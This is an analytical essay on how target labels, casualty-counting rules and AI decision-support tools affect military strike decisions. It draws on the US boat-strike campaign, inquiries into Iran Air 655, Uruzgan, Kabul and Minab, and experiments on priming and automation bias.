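The briefers used the vocabulary of the drone wars, including "target signature" and "enemy KIA". Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told Cohen and colleagues that a signature at sea might be a set of characteristics that leads the military to presume a vessel is running drugs. He added that the government might have more direct intelligence and be withholding it to protect its sources. In Afghanistan, the enemy regularly fired on American troops, while US forces in the boat campaign had not reported being fired on.

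The administration's legal case begins with a notice to Congress of 2 October 2025, in which Trump "determined" that the cartels were armed groups whose actions amounted to an armed attack on the United States. The notice called the resulting fight an armed conflict and suspected smugglers "unlawful combatants". A classified Justice Department opinion reportedly adds that the drugs are lawful military targets because selling them pays for the cartels' side of the war.

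That legal argument makes the cargo the target, so it requires drugs to be on board. But according to The Intercept, Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, disclosed in 2026 that the criteria for choosing a boat do not include whether it is carrying drugs. The military may have other good evidence about what a boat is doing, and most of the officials who spoke to The Intercept believed that the targeted boats were involved in some kind of illicit trade.

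Most of the replies dispute that a war exists. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called drug smuggling a law-enforcement matter and asked the United States to stop the strikes. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, argued that the dead were civilians entitled to due process, because the existence of an armed conflict depends on facts, not on a president's declaration. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, argued more narrowly that officials undermine their own label for the dead when they can't identify them. Some Republicans have also criticized the strikes, including Senator Rand Paul, who called them extrajudicial killings. The Senate nevertheless voted 51 to 48 in October 2025 against taking up a measure to stop them.

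Officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon also deemed survivors of boat strikes "unprivileged belligerents", a term for fighters who have no right to prisoner-of-war status. Even a real combatant is protected from attack once shipwrecked and helpless, and whether survivors are smugglers or terrorists has no bearing on whether they are shipwrecked. After the first strike, two men clung to the wreck for about 45 minutes before Admiral Frank Bradley ordered another missile, which killed them. A US official familiar with Bradley's thinking said the admiral did not regard their waving as a surrender.

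### Who was on the boats?

By May 2026, the boat strikes had killed more than 190 people, and journalists from five countries, working with Airwars, had named about 20 of them. The Guardian's *13 men killed by US military boat strikes identified* lists 13 of those names as new. The reporters found that most of those named were day labourers from very poor coastal towns, often with loose ties to cartels, who worked on the boats because they had few other ways to earn money.

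This reporting challenges the picture of the men as a terrorist organisation's fighters. A labourer paid to run a boat for one night may be guilty of a serious crime without having any lasting role in an armed group. The findings don't show that the men were innocent of smuggling, however. The Associated Press found that Luis "Che" Martínez, who died in the first strike, was a local crime boss who moved drugs and people. The named victims are also not a random sample, since reporters could identify only people whose families or neighbours would talk, and fear of the cartels and the police kept many silent.

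Some of the dead may not have been smugglers. Drug boats of this type usually carry two or three people, but the first boat carried 11. When someone at a briefing asked whether any of them could have been victims of human trafficking, Rear Admiral Brian Bennett replied, "They could be." Southern Command says intelligence confirms each vessel's involvement in trafficking, and Special Operations Command said it knew of no allegations that the strikes had killed trafficking victims.

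### When the count judges the choice

*Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had claimed in its casualty report that the boat strikes killed no civilians. Three weeks later, *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) counted everyone killed in the campaign's first year as a civilian. Airwars also counts people on the boats as civilians, on the advice of legal experts who question the framework for the strikes. The totals differ mainly because the Pentagon assumes the US is at war with the cartels and its critics don't. Neither figure measures how often the military was right about what a boat was doing.

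The older counting rule, as Becker and Shane described it, can also hide a decline in targeting accuracy. Suppose a campaign kills 100 men, 60 of them fighters, and investigators later clear five of the other 40. The rule counts every uncleared man as a combatant, so the record shows 95 combatants and five civilians. Suppose the analysts then get much worse, and only 20 of the next 100 men they kill are fighters. If investigators again clear five, the record shows the same figures as before.

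A commander who relied on this record would conclude that the selection criteria worked and could safely be used again, perhaps more widely. Analysts would come to believe that being near a suspect was strong evidence of guilt, but only because the record was made by counting people near suspects as guilty. The error is hard for people inside the system to discover because each mistake that nobody examines looks like another success.

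Presuming every unidentified man to be a civilian would create the opposite distortion. Proof of membership is often lost when the person dies, so even careful targeting could look reckless. A separate column for "unknown", like New America's, avoids both errors, and a large number in it would show a commander how little the staff knew. Reviewers also need evidence that was not used in the original decision. ODNI described collecting intelligence before, during and after strikes, which is useful if the later evidence can overturn the earlier label. If analysts carry the old label forward, reviewers will always reach the same conclusion.

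In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general opened an inquiry into whether the boat strikes followed the six-phase targeting process, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Watchdog Will Probe US Attacks on Boats in the Caribbean* (2026). Staff could follow every phase and still attack the wrong people if the category they started with was too broad. Checking whether the labels were accurate requires cases in which someone learned what was on the boat.

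The Coast Guard has such cases because it stops boats and searches them. Between September 2024 and early October 2025, it intercepted 212 US-bound boats on suspicion of drug trafficking and found no contraband on 41, or about one in five. This isn't an error rate for the strikes, because the Coast Guard may act on weaker suspicions, crews sometimes throw their cargo overboard, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has testified that forces call off strikes when there is doubt.

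Survivors can also face a court. Ecuadorian prosecutors declined to charge a survivor of an October 2025 strike. Bureaucracy Times' *U.S. Sunk Suspected Trafficking Boats* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US forces handed Ecuador the crews of two vessels they suspected of refuelling drug boats, and a judge freed 28 of the crew members the next day for lack of evidence. The ruling did not settle what the vessels had been doing, and some of the evidence may have been classified or lost when the vessels sank. But the 28 were alive to contest the label, and the court required proof of it.

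## What part did labels play in strikes that were later investigated?

Inquiries into mistaken strikes also provide evidence about the effect of labels. Investigators can often establish who described the target, what words they used, and who relied on the description. They can't repeat the event with a different label, as researchers can in a laboratory, so any conclusion about whether another label would have changed the outcome is a judgment. There is enough evidence to attempt that judgment in four cases: an airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988, a convoy in Afghanistan in 2010, a car in Kabul in 2021, and the school in Minab in 2026.

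### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. In the official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Fogarty compared the Aegis recording with the crew's testimony and radio calls.

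| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew called the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 feet, over the runway | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet, climbing | F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, climbing | F-14, though one officer called out "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft) |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet, climbing, 371 knots | F-14 |
| 06:54 | 12,370 feet, climbing, 380 knots | F-14, descending and gaining speed |

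The first label came from the task force's standing orders, which required crews to identify every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner on a scheduled flight therefore started with the same label as a bomber. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, said afterwards that he would have the rule corrected.

The second label came from a misattributed signal. Aircraft transponders answer radar queries with codes. Any aircraft can send a Mode III code, and only military aircraft send Mode II codes. The airliner sent only a Mode III code. But the sailor responsible for identifying aircraft selected its track near the airport and left his equipment set to receive signals from that spot for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the Mode II code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian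 F-14s. The sailor's display showed the code as though it came from the airliner.

A crew member announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit. Another tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, and the officer in charge of air defence reported an Iranian F-14 to the admiral commanding the task force. Aegis never recorded a Mode II code for the flight.

The crew of the Vincennes also used the label in their warnings. On the military distress frequency, they addressed an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14", while on the international frequency they were still addressing an "unidentified aircraft". The inquiry concluded that the pilot probably wasn't monitoring the international frequency because he was busy with take-off and air traffic control.

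About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a sailor began to report that the aircraft was losing altitude. His own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as the explanation, in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The air defence officer passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything" and that he had reacted to people he considered reliable.

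*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, offers a different explanation, based on another kind of label, the track number. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then replaced it with 4131, which a nearby frigate was using. The old number went to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, the captain asked about 4474 and received an accurate description of the jet instead of the airliner.

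Fogarty found no case of two aircraft sharing a number on the data link at the critical time. But his inquiry's timeline shows that an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when that number belonged to a distant aircraft flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, well above the 380 that Aegis recorded. This supports Cox's explanation, though it doesn't prove that the captain received the wrong aircraft's data.

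### Did the crew trust the machine too much?

Writers on automation cite the Vincennes as a case of people trusting a computer too much. Peter Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009) says the crew believed the computer over hard data that pointed to a civilian aircraft. In 1988, *Time* had reported nearly the opposite, that investigators blamed the sailors for misreading the radar data.

The official record mostly supports Time. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. People made that judgment, and the inquiry found that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats.

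The Vincennes crew overlooked what Aegis recorded, but there was some over-trust too. The identification depended on a code that a sailor saw on a display and attached to the wrong aircraft. Cox also reports that the captain of the frigate USS Sides judged the aircraft to be an airliner but didn't transmit his view because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture.

Crowe thought the label "F-14" made no difference, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. The captain had other reasons for concern, including unanswered warnings, an aircraft heading straight for his ship, and intelligence about possible attacks that weekend.

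But Crowe's argument doesn't account for the people who had only the label to rely on. The admiral approved the captain's request to fire partly because the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14, and he had no time to verify this. The label may also have contributed to the false reports of a descent, which Crist thought "may have been pivotal". The captain of the Sides heard the same label but still saw no threat. He wasn't fighting gunboats, and he could consider the aircraft's climb and the absence of fighter radar.

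Replacing "F-14" with "unknown assumed enemy" would therefore probably not have saved the airliner. The label "unknown, possibly an airliner" might have, because it would have given the crew a reason to look for evidence of a civilian flight. Even this is uncertain, since the captain acknowledged the officer who called out "possible COMAIR" and fired anyway.

After shooting down the airliner, the Vincennes still reported it as an F-14. Crowe then told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. The inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

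### Uruzgan

The officer who approved the strike in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan, depended on a chain of verbal descriptions, whereas the captain of the Vincennes could have checked a console.

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American Predator drone began following three vehicles carrying about 30 people. The drone's crew suspected that the vehicles were bringing fighters to attack a US special forces team operating in a nearby village. The passengers were civilians, including women and small children. After more than three hours, US helicopters fired on the vehicles, killing as many as 23 people, according to the Army investigation led by Major General Timothy McHale.

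Video analysts in Florida watched the drone's video and typed what they saw into a chat room. The drone's crew in Nevada read the messages and described the convoy by radio to an air controller with the special forces team. The controller passed this on to the team's commander, who decided whether to strike. The wording could change at each step, and the crew's transcript, which the military later released, records several of the changes.

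The crew were sceptical when the analysts reported at least one child. The pilot complained that the analysts should have said "possible" child and that they were quicker to identify children than rifles. The crew later told the controller that the analysts counted 21 "MAMs" (military-age males), no women and two "possible children".

The controller asked whether the two possible children were teenagers or toddlers. The drone's camera operator thought they were about 12, closer to adolescents than toddlers. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, and the crew agreed. A later update described the two possible children as one adolescent.

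Some of this may have been honest revision, since figures on drone video are small and blurred, and the analysts changed their count. An adolescent can also fight, and a child who does so can lose protection from attack. But the crew wanted strong evidence before accepting the word "child", while they accepted "military-age male" on the basis of an adult outline alone. The controller's remark about a child with a weapon also shifted attention from the child's age to whether he was dangerous, which his age couldn't establish.

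McHale blamed the drone crew for inaccurate and unprofessional reporting that deprived the commander of vital information. He also criticised the command posts that should have supervised the operation. The crew had interpreted even the convoy's turn away from the village as a possible flanking manoeuvre, so they might have found a hostile explanation for the children too.

Of the four cases, this is the one where a different word was most likely to have prevented the strike. If the commander had heard "at least two children, ages unknown", he would have had a strong reason to wait, especially with the vehicles moving away from his team. He might still have attacked, because he also had reports of weapons and intercepted talk of Taliban fighters gathering nearby. But "adolescent" and "military-age male" left out information that "child" would have given him, and he couldn't easily recover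 it.

### Kabul

The people who decided on a strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 made a similar mistake, even though they had hours of live video. Three days earlier, an Islamic State bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla.

Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul. Drones followed one for about eight hours after it stopped at a place that analysts associated with the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. His stops were part of an ordinary working day, and the containers he loaded into the car held water for his family. When he drove into his courtyard, a missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

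The identification depended on two descriptions, one of a car and one of a building. "White Corolla" was accurate but fitted many vehicles. The building's supposed connection to the Islamic State made this Corolla seem important, and the watchers then interpreted what they saw in light of that connection. To them, a computer bag resembled one that the airport bomber had used, and heavy containers looked like explosives. If the same man had started his day at a building labelled "aid office", the bag and containers would probably have looked like things he needed for work.

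Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported in November 2021 that the strike had resulted from "execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. Said concluded that the military had followed the wrong white Corolla. He found no violation of the law and described the strike as an honest mistake by people who believed they were stopping an attack.

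Said also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before launch. He stressed that the child was easy to miss for people who weren't looking. This is a reasonable defence of the individual operators, but it also describes confirmation bias, because people watching for explosives don't search the same video for children. Said recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's conclusions during a strike.

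Changing the label late in the day would probably have done little. By then, the watchers had spent hours explaining each of the car's stops in terms of a bomb, and they could see the car for themselves. A more cautious label on the building in the morning, such as "possible Islamic State link, unconfirmed", might have left more room for doubt. Still, the main error was connecting this car to the intelligence, and the word "threat" was more a result of that error than a cause of it.

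As with Flight 655, officials kept using the label after the strike. The Pentagon said it had stopped an imminent Islamic State attack, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". Officials cited a second explosion as a sign that the car carried a bomb. After journalists traced Ahmadi's movements, the military admitted on 17 September that it had killed ten civilians.

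### Minab

The label in Minab was older than any of these and was stored in a database. Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school there on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October, when Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that it would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest.

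Sources disagree on the death toll of the Minab school strike. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) puts it at more than 150 people, including 120 children. Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), on the Ukrainian news site Focus, cites a Bloomberg figure of at least 123 children killed. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media gave a total of 182 (168 children and 14 adults), according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

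Officials have said little on the record. Defense Secretary Hegseth said in March that the United States never targets civilians and was still investigating. President Trump said in July that "it is possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to the strike, but he doubted there could be a conclusive report. Unnamed officials have given more specific explanations. According to CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike*, a preliminary US assessment found that the United States was "likely" responsible, had not intentionally targeted the school, and may have used dated intelligence.

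Bloomberg's September investigation gives the fullest account of how the labelling error went uncorrected, and *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises it. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. But walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the compound, and satellite images taken years before the attack showed a playground and sports markings.

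At least some US intelligence analysts noticed these changes, according to officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. Nobody added them to the main database used for targeting, so a planner who consulted it wouldn't have found the evidence that the label was wrong.

Evidence was also available outside the government. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had been visible online for years. The Pentagon declined to comment on this. A search might have found the school, but someone would first have had to doubt the record enough to look.

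The label "Guard facility" also described the wrong feature of the site, because it indicates who owns or runs a site, while the test under the law of war is whether the site's use, purpose, location or nature contributes effectively to military action. Public maps labelled the neighbouring compound a "Cultural Complex" of the Guard, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cohen's sources said that the US military believed the targeted site was a Guard naval base. These descriptions suggest very different uses, but a database entry that recorded only the Guard's ownership would have fitted both.

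### Warnings and the role of Maven

Planners may have had reason to doubt the record. CNN's sources said critical databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war.

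These are serious allegations from anonymous people, and the Pentagon has not published evidence that would confirm or refute them. The reports also don't make clear whether the warning appeared on the entry for this site or applied to a larger set of records. A commander who sees the same warning on hundreds of entries may reasonably think it does little to identify the wrong one. That would explain why someone ignored the warning, but such a broad warning would also be a reason to check the entries before using any of them.

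Maven's role is less clear. Chennamkulath reports that the Pentagon's investigators identified several failures, including heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site and compressed timelines. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners had added hundreds of new locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Central Command declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer asked in March whether AI had played a role in the school strike.

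None of these reports establishes what Maven did with this site. It may only have displayed the old record, in which case the error came from the database and a slower, paper-based process could have repeated it. It may have moved the site up a list because it was recorded as a "Guard facility", making an old mistake look like a new recommendation. Or its image-recognition models may have examined the site and failed to detect signs of a school. Only the last would be a failure of machine vision, but in all three cases the software's speed could have left people less time to notice the playground.

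The military was also slow to examine the error. Within a week, the first two stages of its usual damage review had indicated that the United States hit the school. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. The sources also said Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while strikes continued. A US official disputed part of this criticism, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the failures went back years.

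If the database had listed the target as a "school", planners would almost certainly not have approved it. But that would have corrected a factual error, which rewording "Guard facility" without new information could not have done. A label such as "former Guard site, current use unknown" would have been more accurate and might have prompted someone to check. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders went ahead despite a warning that their information was old. A label expressing doubt would therefore probably have helped only if someone had been required to resolve that doubt before approving the strike.

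## Does a label change a person's decision to shoot?

Experiments can test whether a different label changes the decision to shoot, which the inquiries into Uruzgan, Kabul and Minab could only suggest. So far, a few words have changed a large share of decisions in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others. Most of the experiments used police officers, cadets, students or members of the public rather than working target reviewers.

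### Better judgment or a lower bar

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions made on unclear evidence, distinguishes two effects a label could have. The label could improve discrimination, meaning how well a person tells threats from non-threats, or lower the criterion, meaning the amount of evidence the person needs before firing.

Suppose a guard watches 100 armed and 100 unarmed men on a poor video link.

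| Condition | Armed men shot | Unarmed men shot | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Label improves discrimination | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Label lowers the criterion | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

To calculate the last two columns, convert each percentage into z, its position on a bell curve. On this scale 50 per cent is 0, 69 per cent is 0.5 and 84 per cent is 1, while 31 and 16 per cent are −0.5 and −1. Then:

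d′ = z(armed men shot) − z(unarmed men shot)

c = −½ × [z(armed men shot) + z(unarmed men shot)]

A negative c means that the guard leans towards shooting. Each label helps the guard stop 84 armed men instead of 69, but the guard kills 34 more unarmed men with the label that lowers the criterion. Counting only the armed men stopped would miss this difference.

Lowering the criterion can still be reasonable. If most men with the label really are armed, the guard should need less further evidence. Lowering the criterion by more than the label's accuracy justifies is a mistake.

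### "Appeared to be holding a gun"

Police officers often hear a description of a suspect before seeing them. In November 2014, a dispatcher told an officer that someone was pointing a gun at people. Within seconds of arriving, the officer shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old who was playing with an airsoft pistol.

Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, tested how dispatch information affected 306 serving officers' decisions to shoot in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (Taylor, 2019). Each officer carried a laser gun, heard a recorded call about a possible trespasser and then faced a man on a large video screen, who quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. According to the university's summary, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), 28 per cent of the officers who heard only the original call shot him. An update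 that he "appeared to be holding a gun" raised the figure to 62 per cent, while an update that he appeared to be talking on a phone lowered it to 6 per cent.

This is strong evidence that advance information can change a decision to shoot. Taylor assigned the messages at random, the participants were working officers, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance. But all three figures concern a man with a phone, so they don't show how many real gunmen each message would have helped officers stop. Without that, they can't separate discrimination from the criterion. A report of a gun is also evidence, and officers who ignored such reports would sometimes be killed. Taylor attributes the effect to confirmation bias under time pressure.

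An experiment can separate the two effects only if it also includes armed targets. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018) showed 102 students and 51 police officers photographs of men holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet. Participants had 650 milliseconds to respond. A message appeared before each photograph. Half of the messages described the man as armed, and three in four of these men had a gun. The rest gave only his race and sex, and one in four of these men had a gun.

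The "armed" message made participants more willing to shoot but no better at telling guns from wallets. With the message, they shot 84.1 per cent of the armed men and 20.2 per cent of the unarmed men. Without it, they shot 78.0 and 14.7 per cent. By the formulas above, d′ was about 1.83 with the message and 1.82 without it, while c was −0.08 and 0.14 respectively.

But the participants underreacted to the message. It raised the odds of a gun ninefold, from 1:3 to 3:1. For someone with the same ability to recognise guns, the ideal shift in c is ln 9 ÷ 1.83, or about 1.2, however they weigh the two kinds of error. The participants shifted by about 0.2. They had heard only that the message would "generally" be correct, which may explain some of their caution.

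Johnson and colleagues prefer a model that also takes account of response times. It treats a decision as a build-up of evidence from a starting point to a threshold. In this model, the message moved people's starting point slightly away from shooting, which surprised the researchers. But after the word "armed", evidence for shooting accumulated faster when the man had a gun, and evidence against shooting accumulated more slowly when he didn't. The label seems to have affected how people interpreted the object. If so, a general instruction to be careful might not undo the effect.

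The officers made fewer errors than the students (15 per cent against 21 per cent), but the message influenced both groups. Without advance information, the students' decisions were biased towards shooting Black men, but this bias disappeared when a message gave the man's race beforehand.

### Advice that nobody could check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 students to act as drone operators. In each of 12 trials, the student saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, the student could change the answer, and then the student chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed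 with the student in half of the trials, regardless of whether the student was right.

When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification 58 per cent of the time and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In a second experiment, 423 adults online changed theirs 67 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. These figures cover only the disagreements. People almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy over the whole task probably fell by about half as much.

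The robot's human appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants deferred 65 per cent of the time to a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box, compared with 68 per cent for the talking humanoid. The text-box machine is closer to target nominations, which are also text.

Holbrook and colleagues describe the behaviour as overtrust because the robot had introduced itself as fallible and then gave random advice. But the participants had little opportunity to discover that the advice was random, because nobody told them which answers were correct. A flawless partner would have disagreed with the average student on three or four of the 12 trials, so six disagreements were only weak evidence of a fault. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and the online group thought the robot was better at the task than they were.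 Given those beliefs, changing the answer was sensible. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was competent, based on little more than its own introduction.

People were also more willing to take back a judgment of "enemy" than one of "ally". The machine often led them to reclassify apparent civilians as targets, though less often than the reverse.

The task wasn't meant to resemble military target identification, and staff in a targeting cell don't have to remember symbols from a slideshow. But it shares an important feature with some nominations, because people couldn't determine the answer from the photograph when it reappeared.

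### Labels in plain view

Trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy could check labels much more easily. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe how 81 of them acted as gunners protecting a patrol. In clips of about 20 seconds, a person approached and produced a gun, a phone or a camera. The researchers overlaid some clips with text imitating the output of a computer-vision system. These labels could, for example, mark a person as armed or unarmed, according to *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiments by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. A third of the clips had a correct label, a third an incorrect one and a third none.

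The first 54 trainees watched clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on whether they made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 trainees, but again found no significant effect.

The null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the blurred round had only about 54 decisions for each type of label in each of the two series of clips. For a man in uniform with a rifle, the researchers' model for one blurred series estimated an 87 per cent chance of a correct decision with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. Even that difference was not statistically significant, and it is implausible that a wrong label would improve decisions. A study this small could easily miss a real effect of five or ten percentage points.

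Trainees also made mistakes that a good label might have prevented. One series used an oddly shaped camera. The model estimated that trainees facing a man in uniform with this camera made the right decision only 32 per cent of the time in clear footage, which means they usually shot him. But the model estimated a single label effect for all the objects in a series, so averaging could have hidden a benefit limited to the camera.

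The trainees' reports suggest that they paid more attention to labels when they could see less. After incorrect labels, 34 per cent of answers in the clear round described a harmful effect on the decision, compared with 45 per cent in the blurred round. People are often poor judges of what influenced them, but a different experiment also suggests that they rely more on labels when they see poorly. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano asked participants in virtual reality to identify an advancing soldier as friend or enemy from his camouflage. A display showed a threat assessment and its uncertainty. Participants were cautious about calling the soldier an enemy when he was easy to see, but less cautious when he was far away. Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater reliance on the display.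 This evidence is indirect, because distance alone might also change how readily people call a soldier an enemy.

### When the label is "unknown"

A system can also label a target as unidentified, as the task force's standing orders required for Iran Air Flight 655. Combat identification equipment often sends a signal that friendly transponders answer. This equipment labels a target "friend" if it receives a reply and "unknown" if it does not, so "unknown" covers enemies, civilians and friends whose transponders have failed.

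The correct response to "unknown" depends on who is nearby. Suppose 60 friendly soldiers, 20 civilians and 20 enemies approach a checkpoint, and one in ten of the friendly transponders is broken. The system labels 46 people "unknown", of whom 20 (43 per cent) are enemies. At a second checkpoint with 200 civilians but otherwise the same numbers, the system labels 226 people "unknown" and only 9 per cent are enemies. The equipment works equally well at both, but a soldier who learned to treat "unknown" as a warning at the first checkpoint would be dangerously wrong at the second.

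In signal detection terms, the soldier needs a different criterion in each place, and the word doesn't help the soldier choose it. The Vincennes's label, "unknown, assumed enemy", set the criterion for the crew.

### Officers and algorithms

The two 2026 studies of military samples varied the source of the advice but not the category label, so neither can show whether "militant" leads to more strikes than a neutral term.

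Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler published *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in July. The security researcher Schneier reprints its summary in *AI for Military Support* (2026). The team built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants preferred human officers' advice to the software's until they saw more detail.

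The large sample and realistic interface make this the most relevant evidence on trust in targeting software. It doesn't establish how much people trust the software, because people who prefer a human officer's recommendation to a machine's may trust both too much or both too little. To measure over-reliance directly, researchers have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many people accept them.

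In the West Point study by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, cadets had seven or ten seconds to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice from a human or an algorithm, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They report that cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent after advice from one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an algorithm (6.5 per cent) or a human (6.1 per cent) made almost no difference.

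The comparison group consisted of young, university-educated members of the public from an experiment with 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. This group changed 11.6 per cent of their answers, and the description of the testing hardly affected them. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the ratio between the groups is similar.

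Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as better-calibrated trust, and the cadets' response to the testing information supports this interpretation. Part of the difference may also be due to skill, since people who can identify the aircraft themselves have less reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is about what guessing would achieve.

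Kahn and colleagues also present the Vincennes shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official inquiry doesn't support this account, because people, not Aegis, identified the aircraft.

### Why do the results conflict?

The experiments differed in several ways at once, so no single comparison can establish the cause. The table lists two of the most important differences.

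| Experiment | How often the label or advice was right | Could people check it? | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Always for "phone", never for "gun" | Barely, because the man moved fast | Large |
| Johnson and colleagues | 75 per cent for "armed" | Yes, but in under a second | Small shift towards shooting |
| Holbrook and colleagues | At random | No | Large |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | About half of the labels | Yes, for up to 20 seconds | None detected |
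| Kahn and colleagues (cadets) | At random | Yes, on the easier trials | Small |

Visibility has the most support. The largest effects came from Holbrook's missing symbols and Taylor's fast-moving phone, and the weakest from objects in plain view. There is also support within a single experiment, where Holbrook's students who kept their answers despite the robot's disagreement had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who gave way. The blurred Australian clips produced the main results against this explanation, but that round was too small to be strong evidence.

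Warnings about error explain much less. The Australian researchers told their trainees that labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues suggest that this may have made the trainees sceptical. But Holbrook's robot gave a similar warning and people followed its advice anyway. Seeing the errors was probably more important. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed, which was the right response because half of the labels were wrong. Holbrook's participants received equally worthless advice but never saw its errors.

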